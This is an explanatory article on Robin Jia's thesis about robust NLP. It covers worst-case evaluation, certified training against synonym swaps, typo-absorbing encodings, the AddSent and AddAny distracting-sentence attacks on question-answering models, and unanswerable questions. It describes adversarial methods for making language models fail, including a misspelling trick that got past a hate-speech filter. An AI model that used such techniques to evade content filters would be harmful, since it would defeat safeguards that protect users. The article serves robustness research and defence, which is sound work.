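# Robin Jia's doctoral thesis "Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems"

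## What the thesis means by robustness, and why it tests the worst case

Robin Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, is about why systems that process human language fail on inputs slightly different from the ones they learned from, and how to make them fail less. Jia submitted it to Stanford University's computer science department in August 2020, and Percy Liang supervised the work. Natural language processing (NLP) includes tasks such as translation, question answering and judging whether a film review is favourable. By 2020, neural networks had matched or passed human scores on several of the field's standard tests. Jia argues that the networks' scores overstate what the systems can do.

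The dissertation contains four studies, and each changes a different part of the usual process for building a system. One changes the training procedure to guarantee correct answers when someone swaps words for near-synonyms. Another puts an encoding step in front of the model to absorb typos. A third changes the test data by adding distracting sentences to the passages that question-answering systems read. The fourth changes how people collect training data for tasks where positive cases are very rare.

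### Benchmarks and the in-distribution assumption

Developers build most of these systems with supervised learning. They collect many inputs paired with correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model reproduces those outputs. The developers then test the model on examples they held back. Usually the training and test examples come from the same source and the same collection procedure, so the test is in-distribution. Theory partly supports this practice, because standard learning methods provably generalise well when both sets come from one distribution.

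Jia's main example of such a benchmark is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, *SQuAD* (2016), which Pranav Rajpurkar, Liang and their colleagues built. They sampled 536 of the 10,000 highest-ranked articles in English Wikipedia, then hired crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. A system receives a paragraph and a question and has to return the word or phrase that answers it.

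The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) describes how to calculate the same kind of score. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the system found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the reference is "Isaac Newton" and the system returns "Sir Isaac Newton", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

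In June 2016, the best baseline scored 51.0 F1 on SQuAD and crowdworkers scored 91.2. By August 2020, the top system had reached 95.4. Jia notes that the human answers had one fewer reference answer to match than the systems' answers did. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD's successor, adds that the human score came from a single person's performance and so probably understates human accuracy. But Jia's main complaint is that SQuAD covers one particular distribution of documents and questions, while question answering is a far broader task.

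### Three ways for test data to differ

The dissertation defines robustness as a model's ability to perform well on test data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. Jia settles on this definition after finding two older ones too vague. One of them, Gerald Sussman's, calls a system robust if it behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) later proposed a definition close to Jia's as common ground for the field.

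It is also very broad, since any difference in distribution counts, including harmless ones. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has test examples from kinds of text that its training set leaves out, and models perform very well on them. Jia suspects this is because the same collection procedure produced all the examples. So it matters how the test data differ, and he sorts the possible differences into three kinds, which sometimes overlap.

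- **Changes to single examples.** Someone takes a test example and alters it slightly without changing the correct answer, for instance by adding a typo or rephrasing a sentence. The change may be random, or an adversary may pick it to make the model fail.
- **Reweighting.** The individual examples could all have come from the original source, but their proportions change. A system can do well on average and badly on a small group. Blodgett and colleagues found, for example, that language-identification software more often mistook African American English for something other than English. Reweighting can bring such a group to the front, and in the extreme case the test consists of that group alone.
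- **Extrapolation.** The test examples differ substantially from anything in training. A grammar tool trained on newswire may have to handle blogs, or a researcher may write new examples that probe a single skill. One such test checks whether a model wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".

### From an average to a maximum

The first kind lends itself to a precise statement. Let $p$ be the distribution that supplies inputs $x$ with their correct outputs $y$, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $\ell$ be the loss, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss and the worst-case loss are then

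$$L_{\text{average}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(x',y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples drawn from $p$. The attack surface $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may use. It can be as small as the set of strings one typo away from $x$.

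Suppose a review is 50 characters long and a typo is one character changed, dropped or added. With 26 letters and the space, $N(x)$ holds roughly 2,700 strings. Suppose also that a model judges the original correctly but gets 27 of the 2,700 wrong. Its loss on the original review is 0, and its expected loss on a random typo is about 0.01. Under the maximum, its loss is 1, because an adversary who can try every string will find one of the 27. The maximum is 0 only if the model is right on all 2,700 strings.

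The second formula still averages over examples, so the adversary chooses the typo but not the review. With the 0-or-1 loss, one minus the worst-case loss is therefore the model's robust accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right under every allowed change.

The two numbers can differ greatly. In an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues that Jia cites, BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, scored 90.3% at classifying texts as favourable or unfavourable. Its score fell to 45.8% when an adversary could insert a single one-character typo. The maximum is also hard to compute if the adversary may alter many words at once, because $N(x)$ then grows exponentially with the length of the text and soon has too many members to check.

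### The argument for testing the worst case

Jia's case for caring about the second formula runs roughly as follows.

1. A system has solved a language task only if it gives reasonable answers on any input that is easy for a person well versed in the language.
2. So no adversary should be able to find an input that is easy for people and defeats the system.
3. High in-distribution scores do not show that such inputs are absent.
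4. So anyone who wants to know whether a system has solved the task must also test it on deliberately chosen hard cases.

Jia presents the second claim as a rephrasing of the first. A system is right on every easy input exactly when there is no easy input on which it is wrong. The adversary is a method of searching for counterexamples that random sampling would seldom find.

Jia finds the same idea in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator questions a hidden respondent to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The interrogator therefore has good reason to ask the questions most likely to expose a machine. For Jia, this hostility is only a means of making the questions hard and varied enough. The parallel is imperfect because Turing offered passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligent behaviour, not a necessary one. Jia also needs to show that a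 system which fails has not solved the task, and for that he relies on the requirement that the inputs be easy for people.

His other precedent comes from the linguist Richard Montague, who gave every adjective the complicated type that only some adjectives require, a function from properties to properties. An adjective like "red" can simply pick out a set of things, so that red cars are whatever is both red and a car. But "big" and "alleged" need the more complicated type, since a big flea is not a big thing and an alleged intruder may be no intruder at all. Barbara Partee called Montague's strategy "generalizing to the worst case". It suits a theory of meaning, which a single counterexample can refute, but it may not suit an engineered product, which can be useful despite some errors.

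#### Do high scores hide failures?

Jia has direct evidence for the claim about in-distribution scores. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on SQuAD and then tested it, without further training, on other question-answering datasets. It scored 86.5 F1 on SQuAD but 35.6 on TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia enthusiasts and whose passages come from a later search of Wikipedia and the web.

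TriviaQA may simply be harder. We can check this because Yogatama and colleagues also trained the same architecture on a mixture of all their datasets.

| Test dataset | F1 after training on SQuAD alone | F1 after training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (who did what to whom) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
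| QA-ZRE (facts about entities) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

On TriviaQA and QA-ZRE, most of the shortfall disappears with suitable training data, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain it. On QuAC, the model does poorly even after training on that dataset, so little of the drop comes from transfer. The TriviaQA test set had only 300 examples, but the resulting margin of error, about six points, is far too small to explain the 51-point gap. The result shows that an in-distribution score can be misleading. But it comes from extrapolation between two datasets that nobody designed to make a model fail, so it leaves open whether testing against an adversary is the best way to discover this.

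This version of BERT had 110 million parameters and is long out of date. The nearest evidence for current models comes from a Google study, *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Under the strict score, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four for each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

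Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer every question in a family correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster, with the models reliable on most families and repeatedly wrong on a few. When errors cluster like this, a good average is least informative about the next question, and a deliberate search for failures is useful.

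Two things limit how far this result supports Jia. First, Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a mild form of adversarial selection, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Second, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, whereas the dissertation is about text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly addresses the selection problem. Each of its 2,876 visual questions had to pass a check that people can solve it, regardless of how models performed, and models still showed consistent weaknesses. For language alone, the evidence that top models fail on easy inputs is weaker than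 it was in 2020.

### Objections

People also fail the standard in the first premise if it is taken literally. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-try scores. "Easy for a competent person" has to mean something like "most competent people get it right", and the exam follows this reading by requiring at least three of four raters to answer each seed question correctly. Even so, Jia concedes that it is unrealistic to expect current models to be ready for any question an interrogator might think of. He therefore limits the adversary to little more than swapping in near-synonyms, making typos or adding a sentence.

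These limited tests still bear on understanding. Jia borrows the notion of systematicity from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, under which anyone who understands "John likes the dog" also understands "The dog likes John". A model that judges a review correctly and then changes its verdict when "found" becomes "discovered" lacks a very basic form of this ability. Because the tests are limited, passing one shows only that a system withstands those particular changes, though failing one still shows that it has not solved the task. Jia says that coping with synonyms is necessary for systematic understanding but clearly not sufficient.

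Another worry is that the training data may not contain what a model needs to generalise, in which case it would be unfair to fault the model for failing. Jia accepts that this can happen when training and test data differ too much, so he mostly chooses small changes between them, where success should be possible in principle. For rare positive cases, he instead collects different training data.

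Testing small changes is sensible but has problems. A small change to the text can greatly change its meaning, yet the worst-case formula holds the correct answer $y$ fixed while the text varies. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a significant portion of supposedly harmless alterations changed the right answer or left human raters in disagreement about it. A model that "fails" on such examples may not have made a mistake. They also cite a finding from image recognition that robustness to artificial changes may bring little or no robustness to naturally occurring ones. If the same is true for language, a model could pass every typo test and still do badly on TriviaQA, which is the failure Jia opens his case with. Wang and colleagues consider this question underexplored in NLP.

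The last objection is that users mostly need good average performance, since someone translating ordinary sentences has little reason to care about the worst of 2,700 misspellings. Jia responds with an incident from 2017, when a man posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook and the site's machine translation turned it into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them". Israeli police arrested him and held him for several hours.

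The incident shows that a rare error can matter more than many correct translations. It is a weaker argument for adversarial testing, because no adversary chose the post. The man had simply phrased his greeting in an uncommon way. The error was serious because of its consequences, but the maximum in the formula, at least with the 0-or-1 loss, treats harmless and disastrous mistakes alike. Jia has better support in cases where someone is searching for errors. Spammers rewrite their messages until a filter lets them through, and Hosseini and colleagues got past Google's Perspective API, a service for detecting hateful comments, with spellings such as "idiiot". Once such a trick works, people will repeat it, and the rare input will become common.

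Averages are also misleading when a task has many steps, as Rojas points out about AI agents. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 23 steps fails more often than not. But protecting against the worst case can lower a model's standard accuracy, meaning its average accuracy on unaltered examples. Jia reports that this tends to happen in image recognition with methods that make models more robust to adversarial changes. In NLP the results are more mixed, and some forms of adversarial training have raised standard accuracy.

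## Guarantees against changed words and typos

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the wording of an input changes but the meaning does not. Two of the dissertation's four studies deal with this fault, one for near-synonyms and one for typos. In both, Jia wanted proof that no allowed change causes an error, which is a stronger guarantee than withstanding the attacks someone has tried.

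### Too many variants to check

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an adversary replace any or all words of a text with words from fixed lists of similar ones. They tested mainly on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a model has to judge positive or negative. The median review has $10^{31}$ variants, and the worst case has $10^{271}$. Checking every variant of the median review would take about 300 trillion years at a billion variants a second.

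An attack program can search for a variant that the model misclassifies, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof can instead show that the model classifies every variant of an example correctly. The share of test examples with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a model may be right on every variant of a review even when nobody can prove it.

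### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues' proofs use interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for images. They calculate the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take across all variants, instead of running the network on each one.

1. The network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For every place in the list, the method records the lowest and highest value among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words.
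2. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. To get the highest possible sum, take the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. For the lowest sum, do the reverse.
3. Many layers then apply a monotonic function, one that never falls as its input rises. An example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Here it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range.
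4. Where the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, the extremes are among the four products of their end points.
5. Softmax turns a set of scores into shares that add up to 1. A share is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible.
6. The final range is for the output. If an output above 0 means "positive" and the whole range lies above 0, every variant gets that verdict. For a review that really is positive, this is a certificate.

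The rules for products and softmax were new. Many language models need them, including LSTMs, which read a text word by word while updating a memory, and models with attention, which weigh words against each other. If score $s_j$ lies between $\underline{s}_j$ and $\overline{s}_j$, the highest possible share for score $c$ is

$$\frac{e^{\overline{s}_c}}{e^{\overline{s}_c}+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\underline{s}_j}}$$

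In an invented example, a review reads "superb film". The adversary may replace "superb" with "great" or "excellent", and "film" with "picture" or "movie", which makes nine variants, counting the original. Each word is represented by a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| First word | $x_1$ | Second word | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | picture | −1 |
| superb | 3 | film | 0 |
| excellent | 4 | movie | 1 |

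Suppose the network computes $a=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $b=\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, and its output is $a+b-2$. Since $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, $a$ lies between 1 and 5 and $b$ between 2 and 4. The output is then at least 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and at most 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. This whole range is above 0, so we know, without trying any of the nine variants, that the network classifies them all as positive.

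Suppose that only the last step changes, so that the output is $a-b+1.5$. Both sums are always positive, so ReLU has no effect and the output equals $x_2+1.5$, which is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. The network is again right on all nine variants. But the method combines the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$ and gets 1 − 4 + 1.5 = −1.5 as the lower end of the range. Because this is negative, there is no certificate. The lowest $a$ requires the word "great" and the highest $b$ requires "excellent", and no variant has both. The method doesn't track which word produced which number, so the excess width of the ranges can grow from layer to layer.

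### Training for the certificate

With bounds this loose, researchers can certify almost nothing about a network trained in the normal way. Jia and colleagues therefore include the bound in the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\kappa\,u(x,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the normal loss on the original text, and $u$ is the method's upper bound on the worst-case loss over all variants. The number $\kappa$ sets the balance between them and was 0.8 for IMDB. Lowering $u$ improves the true worst case and also favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

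Jia and colleagues started training with boxes of zero size and grew them to full size as training went on. When they used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy on their development data fell from 72.5% to 67.6%. They also added a layer that adjusts the word vectors before the method draws the boxes, so that similar words fit into smaller boxes. Without this layer, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

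They compared this training with normal training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts. The results below are for 1,000 test reviews and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans a text a few words at a time.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
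|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

With certified training, the robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. With data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because the bounds are loose for a network that was not trained to tighten them. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

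Certified training lowered standard accuracy from 89% to 81%. The certified network scored only 86% on its own training reviews, so it was underfitting, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long as in normal training. Attacks on the certified network succeeded mostly on reviews where it was already unsure. It had been more than 70% confident in the right answer in only 14% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

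In an early version, the adversary's lists covered 50,000 words but left out most names of films and actors. Jia found that the network relied heavily on these names because the adversary could not replace them. Names help to predict a verdict when a film gets mostly good reviews, but they are useless for films that are not in the training data. Jia noticed the problem only because accuracy was much worse on the IMDB test set than on his development data. The development data came from the same films as the training data, while the test set covers different ones. He then deleted every word outside the adversary's vocabulary before giving the text to the network. The early version's certificates could all have been valid, since proving that a verdict will not change does not show that it has a sound basis.

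### What the certificate covers

The guarantee's value depends on whether the replacements in the word lists preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from Alzantot and colleagues, who took the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, then used a language model to filter out replacements that made the text too improbable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether Alzantot's attack preserved the meaning of IMDB reviews. The average rating was 2.70 out of 5, where 4 meant "agree". They also tightened the rules of another attack, TextFooler, until raters on average agreed that it preserved meaning. Its success rate against BERT on IMDB then fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

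Jia and colleagues had already made Alzantot's rules stricter. They compared each replacement with the original text, so repeated substitutions could not move a word further and further from its original meaning, and they gave their language model more context. Some replacements still changed the meaning. In the altered reviews they print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "incredible" becomes "unthinkable" and "till" becomes "unless". A review that says a film has "some of the toughest writing and directing" of the year is no longer clearly negative.

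The normal network is therefore probably less fragile than its 7.9% suggests, because some of its errors are on texts whose meaning changed. The certified 74.2% is more reliable, since a proof that covers a long list of variants also covers the true synonyms among them. But certified training pushes the network to treat "worst" and "toughest" alike, which may explain part of the loss in standard accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may add a lot of noise to training.

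The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the lists. The method works only if the text keeps the same number of words, so it cannot handle insertions, deletions or rearrangements. Jia gives the example of "Pat showed a nice demo" and "Pat's demo was nice", an ordinary paraphrase that no word-for-word substitution can produce.

Jia also could not apply the method to BERT, which by then was the basis of the strongest systems. BERT uses non-monotonic activation functions, which have no tight bounds. It splits rarer words into pieces, so replacing a word can change the length of the input. It is also much deeper than the networks in the study, which makes the bounds looser.

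### Encodings that absorb typos

Certified training has to start again for every new task and type of network, so Jia wanted a defence that people could build once and put in front of any model. Treating all neighbouring near-synonyms as the same word would merge words with opposite meanings, because the neighbours form long chains. Jia and his colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

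For typos, grouping works much better. Erik Jones, Jia and two colleagues developed this approach in 2020 and called it robust encodings. An encoding function replaces each word of the input with a representative of its group, and a model such as BERT then learns the task from the encoded text. A good encoding function has stability, which means that it gives a text and its misspelled versions the same encoding, or very few different ones. It also has fidelity, which means that it still gives different texts different encodings, so that the model has enough information to do the task.

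These goals conflict. For example, a single typo can turn either "at" or "abet" into "aet", and either "abet" or "about" into "abot". Putting all three words in one group gives perfect stability, but the model can then no longer tell "at" from "about", which are both common. Giving each word its own group lets the model tell them apart but loses that stability. A good compromise is to separate "at" from "about" and accept some instability for "abet", which is rare. The function maps a misspelling to the most frequent word it could have come from, so "aet" counts as "at".

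To make this compromise across 100,000 words, Jones and colleagues score a grouping $C$ by

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\text{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C),\qquad \text{Stab}(C)=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,n(w)$$

where $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ and $n(w)$ is the number of different encodings its typos can produce. The fidelity term, Fid, penalises groups that contain several frequent words. The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair that improves the score most, until no merger helps. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.3. Each group's most frequent word represents it, so BERT still receives ordinary English words.

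The adversary could make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or changing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has over 431 million such variants. But a sentence's variants usually have so few distinct encodings that the researchers could check them all. They counted the rare examples with more than 10,000 encodings as errors. This gives the robust accuracy itself rather than upper and lower bounds on it.

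They tested the encodings on six classification tasks, such as judging reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They couldn't check every variant for the other systems, so they tested those with a limited attack that tried only a few typos per word.

| System (average of six tasks) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under limited attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
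| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The comparison favours the other systems, because a stronger attack could only lower their scores, yet the encodings still score 36 points higher. The encodings also lower standard accuracy by ten points, so users get less accurate results even on text without typos.

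The average also obscures a failure on RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Robust accuracy there was 49.8%, and standard accuracy fell from 71.1% to 59.2%. A program that always gave the more common of the two answers would score at least 50%, and no typo could change its answers. The encodings therefore discarded too much information for the guarantee to be useful on RTE. They did far better on film reviews, where robust accuracy was 80.7%.

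The amount of accuracy lost by using the defence depends on which changes it has to handle. When the adversary could only shuffle a word's inner letters, the researchers grouped words with the same first letter, the same last letter and the same letters in between. Shuffling never moves a word out of its group, so robust and standard accuracy were identical, averaging 81.4%, less than five points below normal BERT.

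### Certificates for larger models

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced another way to bring certificates to large models. It uses interval bounds only for a shallow first stage, because the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth. It then adds random noise to that stage's output and averages a deeper network's predictions over many noisy copies. If one answer leads by a wide enough margin in the average, no allowed substitution can change the prediction. The method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and can be used with Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Because the average is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

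Work on small networks has continued. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a network to limit how steeply its output can change as the word vectors move. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly that slope can change, and apply this to CNNs and LSTMs. For their IMDB CNN, they report 80.3% to 92.3% accuracy under three attacks. They attacked only reviews that the network had already classified correctly, which is why these scores can exceed its standard accuracy of 79.4%. As a share of all reviews, the scores are roughly 64% to 73%. Bouri and colleagues call their measure certified accuracy, but it measures resistance to particular attacks, so it cannot be compared with Jia's 74.2%.

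Guarantees for chatbots are usually hard to obtain because the models are large and expensive to run, and their internal workings are often inaccessible. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid the last problem by treating the model as a black box. They make 1,000 copies of an input, replace randomly chosen words in each with synonyms, discard copies whose meaning has drifted, and take a vote among the model's answers to the rest. The guarantee is based on how often the random replacements would replace the words an adversary changed. Suppose an input has ten words and each copy keeps only one. If the adversary changes three words, a copy keeps a changed word 30% of the time. Each answer's share of the vote can then shift by at most 30 percentage points, so a lead of 80 points is safe.

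With ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, the certificates held at 95% confidence for an average of 1.58 changed words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. They apply only to the voting procedure, so asking the chatbot a single question carries no guarantee. They also apply to a shortened input, from which a language model has removed the less important words, and an adversary who edits the full text might change which words it removes. The proof also assumes that the replacement words depend only on which positions the procedure hides, but synonyms depend on the hidden words themselves, which the adversary may have changed.

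## Telling apart texts that look alike: distracting sentences, unanswerable questions and rare positives

The certificates and encodings address oversensitivity, in which a model changes an answer it should keep. Overstability is the opposite fault, in which a model treats two texts alike although a small change has altered the meaning. For example, an overstable model confuses "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares most of its words but describes a different person and year. Reducing oversensitivity doesn't fix overstability and can make it worse. Giving every input the same answer would eliminate oversensitivity but make a model as overstable as possible.

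### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for overstability by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The added sentence shares many words with the question but does not answer it, so the correct answer stays the same. One example asks "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" about a paragraph that says Nikola Tesla left for Prague in January 1880. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps.

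1. A program changes the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The example becomes "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list covering 26 types. Here it picks "Chicago".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement, which may be clumsy: "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."
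4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tests all the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks a version at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny's text need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces one, often with a word from the question, to lower the model's expected score. This takes many queries and requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to answers. A shorter version of the method produced "tesla move move other george", and the model answered "george".

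Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions, and Jia later added newer systems, including a group of BERT models whose answers are combined by voting. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems (2017 or earlier) | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BERT (2018) | 91.5 | 61.1 | 70.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

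AddAny was more damaging still. On the four systems that Jia and Liang attacked with it, the average fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

People score 13 points lower under AddSent, mostly because of how the test is scored. Three crowdworkers voted on the answer for each version of a paragraph, and AddSent counted the worst result from up to five versions. If each vote has a 5% chance of being wrong by accident, at least one of five will be wrong 23% of the time. AddOneSent uses only one version, so it better measures how much the added sentences mislead people. They lost 3.4 points on that test, while BERT lost 20.8.

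The wrong answers support this reading. When the four main systems erred under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, while people did so in only 27.3% of their new errors. Jia and Liang also checked 100 added sentences that had fooled one system. Only one could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The systems apparently relied on matching words. Of the questions that one system still got right after AddSent added a distracting sentence, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it began getting wrong. Changing one word of a long question still leaves a distracting sentence that shares most of the question's words, while changing one word of a short question may remove nearly all of the overlap.

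### Training on the attack

The obvious remedy is to train on distracting sentences. Jia and Liang did this with BiDAF, one of the sixteen systems. They used the sentences as the third step produced them, because crowdworkers would have cost too much. BiDAF's AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the 75.1 it scored on unaltered paragraphs.

They then changed the attack by putting the distracting sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for people. The retrained system scored 39.2 on this version, and a system trained without distracting sentences scored 34.3. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the original fake answers.

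Jia considers distracting sentences hard to use as a challenge for developers. Developers who know how the sentences are made can train their systems for that one procedure, and the systems can learn little else, while those who don't know face an enormous space of possible sentences with no guidance. Typos and near-synonyms, by contrast, stayed difficult even when developers knew the rules, because nobody could train on every combination.

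### Unanswerable questions

Jia traces the weakness to SQuAD, where every question has an answer in its paragraph. A system only has to find the phrase that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports the answer. Unanswerable questions remove this shortcut, and the first step of AddSent already produces them, since the paragraph about Tesla has no information on where Tadakatsu went.

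The dissertation discusses unanswerable questions at the end of the chapter on distracting sentences, not in a chapter of their own. There Jia looks back at SQuAD 2.0, the dataset he built with Rajpurkar and Liang in 2018. *Know What You Don't Know* explains that crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions for the dataset that could not be answered from their paragraphs. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader might answer with the name of the act.

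A system gets full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question and none for answering it. The best system in June 2018 scored 66.3 F1 on the whole test set, while people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The questions also seemed much harder than automatically generated ones. The same system scored 67.6 on development data, but 89.6 when the researchers generated the unanswerable questions with AddSent's word-swapping rules and trained it on those.

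By August 2020 the best score on SQuAD 2.0 had reached 93.0, above the human figure. Jia concluded that he and his colleagues had been too influenced by the distracting sentences. They had looked for questions that seemed difficult and paid too little attention to diversity, and the questions were no longer very hard once models could train on them. He added that real users might not ask such questions. The dataset's own analysis gives his criticism some support. Of 100 sampled unanswerable questions, 41 relied on an antonym or a swapped name, number or date, which are the changes AddSent makes.

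Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared SQuAD 2.0 with questions from people who did not know the answer. A leading system correctly classified 94.1% of SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable or unanswerable. The figure was 82.5% on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and 79.4% on TyDi QA, for which native speakers of 11 languages wrote questions.

This fits Jia's view that the handwritten questions were too uniform, but the comparison is imperfect. A document in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average, while SQuAD 2.0 gives only one per question. Two annotators of Natural Questions agree only 78.9% of the time, so some apparent errors are matters of judgement. Annotators agree more often on TyDi QA, but Asai and Choi used a baseline system for that dataset.

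### When positives are rare

Another way to get unanswerable questions is to pair each question with documents about other things. These pairs would be very diverse, but most would be easy, and the SQuAD 2.0 researchers had rejected them for that reason. Jia came to think that this judgement depended on having roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A search engine has to reject almost every page on the web, so even a low error rate would let through too many irrelevant ones.

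Suppose 100 of a million question-document pairs are positive, meaning that the document answers the question. A system finds all 100 and wrongly accepts 1% of the 999,900 negatives, which is 9,999 pairs. It classifies 99% of all pairs correctly, but only 100 of the 10,099 pairs it accepts are positive, so its precision is about 1%.

Jia therefore uses average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, we rank all pairs by the system's score, note the precision at each positive, and average these values. If the only two positives rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and average precision is 0.75.

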